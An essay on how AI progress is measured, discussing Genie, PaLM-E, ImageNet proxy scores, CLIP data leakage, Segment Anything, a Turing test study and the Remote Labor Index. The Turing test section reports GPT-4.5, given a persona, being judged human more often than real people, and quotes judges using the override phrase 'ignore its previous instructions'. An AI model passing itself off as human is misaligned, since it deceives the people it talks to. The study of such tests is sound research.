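The claim that vision has no environment has become less true. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, presented in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it in real time. DeepMind has used such worlds to test an agent. The company also listed weaknesses that Xie's group would recognise: the agent could take only a limited range of actions, several independent agents in one world were hard to model, and a session lasted a few minutes.

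The first Genie, trained in 2024, also blurs the distinction between sampling and simulating. Its developers trained it on videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It inferred a small set of actions from the changes between frames, which a user could then use to steer. Training on a large enough sample of the world had produced a rough simulator, though it can only be as faithful as its videos.

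Robot control is a more direct test of whether a model needs the group's pipeline before it can act. An early example is PaLM-E, which Danny Driess and colleagues at Google presented in March 2023. They started from a language model trained on text and added images and readings from robots. PaLM-E planned tasks in words, and separate programs carried out the movements. It did better at the robot tasks when it was trained on general pictures and text as well as robot data than when it was trained on robot data alone. Xie's group counted it as progress towards unifying the field, but warned that the real world is much more complicated than anything researchers had simulated. PaLM-E suggests that a model can learn to plan for a robot largely from sampled data, but it provides less evidence about whether a model can learn the movements that way.

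It is harder to say why vision fell behind language. The cause may be the lack of an environment, as Xie's group thinks, or the shortage of large and varied visual data that Bai's group described. To find out, someone would have to train two similar models on the same number of frames, let only one choose its own actions, and give both the same tests.

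## Telling real ability from a good score

Choosing those tests would be a problem in itself, because Xie and colleagues think the usual ones are no longer a good guide to ability. They call them proxy tasks, meaning narrow, easily scored tasks, such as labelling images, that stand in for the broader ability researchers want. Under the heading "Proxy Is Dying!", they argue that higher scores meant progress while vision programs were weak, but that pursuing higher scores with strong programs can lead away from general ability.

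Xie's group uses ImageNet-1K as its main example. In this standard test, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The best accuracy rose from under 50% before AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to over 90% by 2023. In many papers, researchers were still trying to raise accuracy, often by adding about 0.5 points to a baseline of around 85%. The group says that implementation tricks could then contribute more to the gain than the new idea.

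On ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 photographs, a gain of 0.5 points means 250 more photographs classified correctly. That is probably more than luck, since the choice of photographs typically shifts a score of 85% by only about 0.16 points. It's harder to tell what caused the gain. Someone who proposes a new network design may also train it for longer or alter the training pictures in new ways. In 2021, Ross Wightman and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a design from 2015, from about 75% to 80% just by training it better.

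The claim that pursuing a proxy score leads away from general ability is stronger. Xie's group illustrates it with a drawing in which general vision and a perfect proxy score are two separate destinations. For example, a walker might head due east to a town 100 km away but really need to reach a village 90 km east and 30 km north. The town stands for the perfect score and the village for general vision. The first 90 km of walking cut the distance to the village from 95 km to 30 km, but the last 10 km increase it to nearly 32 km.

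This could happen, but the drawing isn't evidence that it has. If the village were 110 km east, walking towards the town would still bring the walker closer to the village. Nobody has measured where general ability lies relative to a perfect ImageNet score. The half-point papers are better evidence of wasted effort than of movement in the wrong direction.

Xie's group narrows three popular claims of the time, about CLIP, Segment Anything and chatbots. These cases suggest checking, respectively, whether the answer was in the training data, whether the skill carries over to another task, and who is judging. These checks are a reading of the paper; Xie's group doesn't list them or give a procedure for telling real ability from a good score.

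### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI trained CLIP, which it released in 2021, on 400 million images paired with text from the web. The model learned to match each image with its text. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a Siberian husky" and picks the best match. Researchers called this "zero-shot" recognition because CLIP hadn't trained on the labelled photographs that came with the test.

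But CLIP may have seen many huskies with the word "husky" next to them, in which case it learned the concept in the ordinary way from different training data. Xie and colleagues think this explains most zero-shot results, and consider it unclear whether deep learning can recognise concepts it has never seen. They allow for special cases, such as a program that has learned "dog", "cat" and "dog's head" and might work out "cat's head" by combining them.

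Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues tested the suspicion in 2024 by counting how often each concept appeared in the training data of CLIP and similar models. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain in accuracy took about ten times as many examples. This supports Xie's group, because the accuracy of a model that could really recognise unseen concepts would depend much less on how often a concept appeared in the training data.

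The group prefers the term "open-world" because it describes what a user may ask for and doesn't imply that the concept was missing from the training data. The new name only partly fixes the problem, because they define open-world recognition as recognising any concept, whether or not it has appeared before, which still includes the unseen concepts they have doubts about.

The same check applies to their own trials of GPT-4. They took their GRE questions from a public practice website, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them or on close variants. Its perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of real ability than it looks.

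### Segment Anything and the sleeve

Segment Anything is the closest the group comes to an example of a program going in the wrong direction. They complain that it relies on colour, which can make it cut off an arm at the sleeve. They also think it has probably over-fitted to its own task, learning habits that work there but not elsewhere, and that this weakened its ability to classify what it finds.

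A cut at the sleeve isn't always a mistake, since a bare forearm is a reasonable region. The program also returns a few candidates for each request, so another may cover the whole arm. A moth on bark would make a better test, because colour helps little. Segment Anything did poorly on camouflaged objects in two April 2023 papers that Xie's group cites. Tianrun Chen and colleagues, who wrote one of them, improved the results by adding small trainable parts to the network.

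The camouflage results support the point about colour. The claim about classification has less evidence because the group gives no scores for it. The group also lists several tasks to which other researchers had successfully transferred the program, including tracking objects and filling in missing parts of photographs, though often with additional training or help from other programs.

### The Turing test and its judges

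Xie's group denied that any chatbot had seriously passed the Turing test, by which they meant a test judged by people who knew AI well. Other judges might be easier to fool, so whether a chatbot passes depends partly on who is judging.

Two years later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 students and online workers. In each of 1,023 games, a judge spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time, then picked the one that seemed human. A judge who guessed at random would pick the program half the time.

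| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games. When GPT-4.5 played this character, judges took it for human more often than they did the actual humans. The group's 2023 verdict is now out of date, at least for ordinary judges and short conversations.

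It's less clear whether experts could still tell the program from a person. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models weren't consistently more accurate, which is some evidence that expertise doesn't help. But Jones and Bergen didn't specifically recruit AI experts, leaving that to future work. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, but they did best when they said something strange or used a known trick, such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions. An expert would probably try these early, so the result might be different with a panel of AI researchers and an hour for each conversation.

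Playing the character doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model better at solving problems. The instructions told the model not to have wide knowledge, to leave out apostrophes and to keep most replies under five words. This fits the group's view that a useful AGI may not need to behave like a person.

### Why researchers still need fixed tests

An obvious objection is that researchers need fixed tests to compare systems, because otherwise each laboratory could show its best conversations and declare success. Xie's group partly accepts this. A footnote says that older language tasks such as translation are still important in some real applications, but that researchers are unlikely to keep studying them in the old way because a chatbot can do them when asked.

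There is also good evidence that working to raise a test score can lead to real improvement. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet photographs, following the original method as closely as they could, and retested existing programs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated the programs' ability. But the programs that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, and the gaps between programs were larger. Years of competition on one test set had produced better classifiers, not just programs that suited those pictures. The experiment doesn't show whether a better classifier is closer to AGI, since the new test was still classification.

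Xie and colleagues also depend on fixed tests. Their claim that performance levels off as researchers add more generated rooms is based on navigation and recognition scores. They also expect the quality of generated images to become a direct measure of how well pre-training has worked. Their case is therefore much stronger against treating one old score as the goal than against fixed tests in general.

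### Paid work as a test

A newer kind of test uses work somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

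The researchers first tried detailed scoring checklists, but an agent could meet the items and still produce unprofessional work. They switched to an overall judgement, and the evaluators agreed 94% of the time. They hold back 230 of the projects to keep the answers out of training data.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and the results table in *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its score as 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

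Some of the early rise may have come from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, explained in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that it had paired the newer models with stronger "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. In the original tests, GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one set of scaffolding and 0.8% with another. As with ImageNet, the score measures a whole system, but people tend to credit one part of it. The distinction doesn't matter to a client who only wants a finished floor plan.

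The index does well on the checks suggested by the paper's three cases. Most of the projects are private, they cover 23 categories of work, and people judge the results as a client would. But judging a project takes only about 11 minutes on average, so an evaluator could miss a mistake buried in a large spreadsheet. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between evaluators to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

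They also left out work that involves talking to the client or working on a team, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean agents could do all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about this index and two others. They expect progress on such tests to go along with practical usefulness, but the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean AI could take over a whole profession.

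The index is still a proxy task by the group's definition, and developers could start optimizing for it as they did for ImageNet. But the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, on many kinds of projects that were mostly hidden. That rise is hard to attribute to a trick that adds half a point, and it is strong evidence that general-purpose models became much better at real work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure performance on easily checked tasks. The gap likely exists in part because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. A proof checker or software tests can reward a model millions of times, while an expert can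 read only a limited number of research papers. If so, the tests that are easiest to score will tend to make AI look more generally able than it is.

Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence comes from asking leading agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Leading AI conferences also reject about three quarters of submissions, nearly all of them written by people, so rejection alone doesn't show that the agents are far below human researchers. How bad the papers were matters more, and Kapoor and colleagues call the reviewers' verdict unambiguous.

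The freelance projects are harder to check than a proof but more clearly specified than a research paper. No program can reliably check whether a logo is good, but the agent has a brief describing what the client wants. Since agents have improved so much on these projects, the lack of an automatic checker can't be the only thing holding them back in research. A researcher also has to decide which question is worth asking without a brief to work from.
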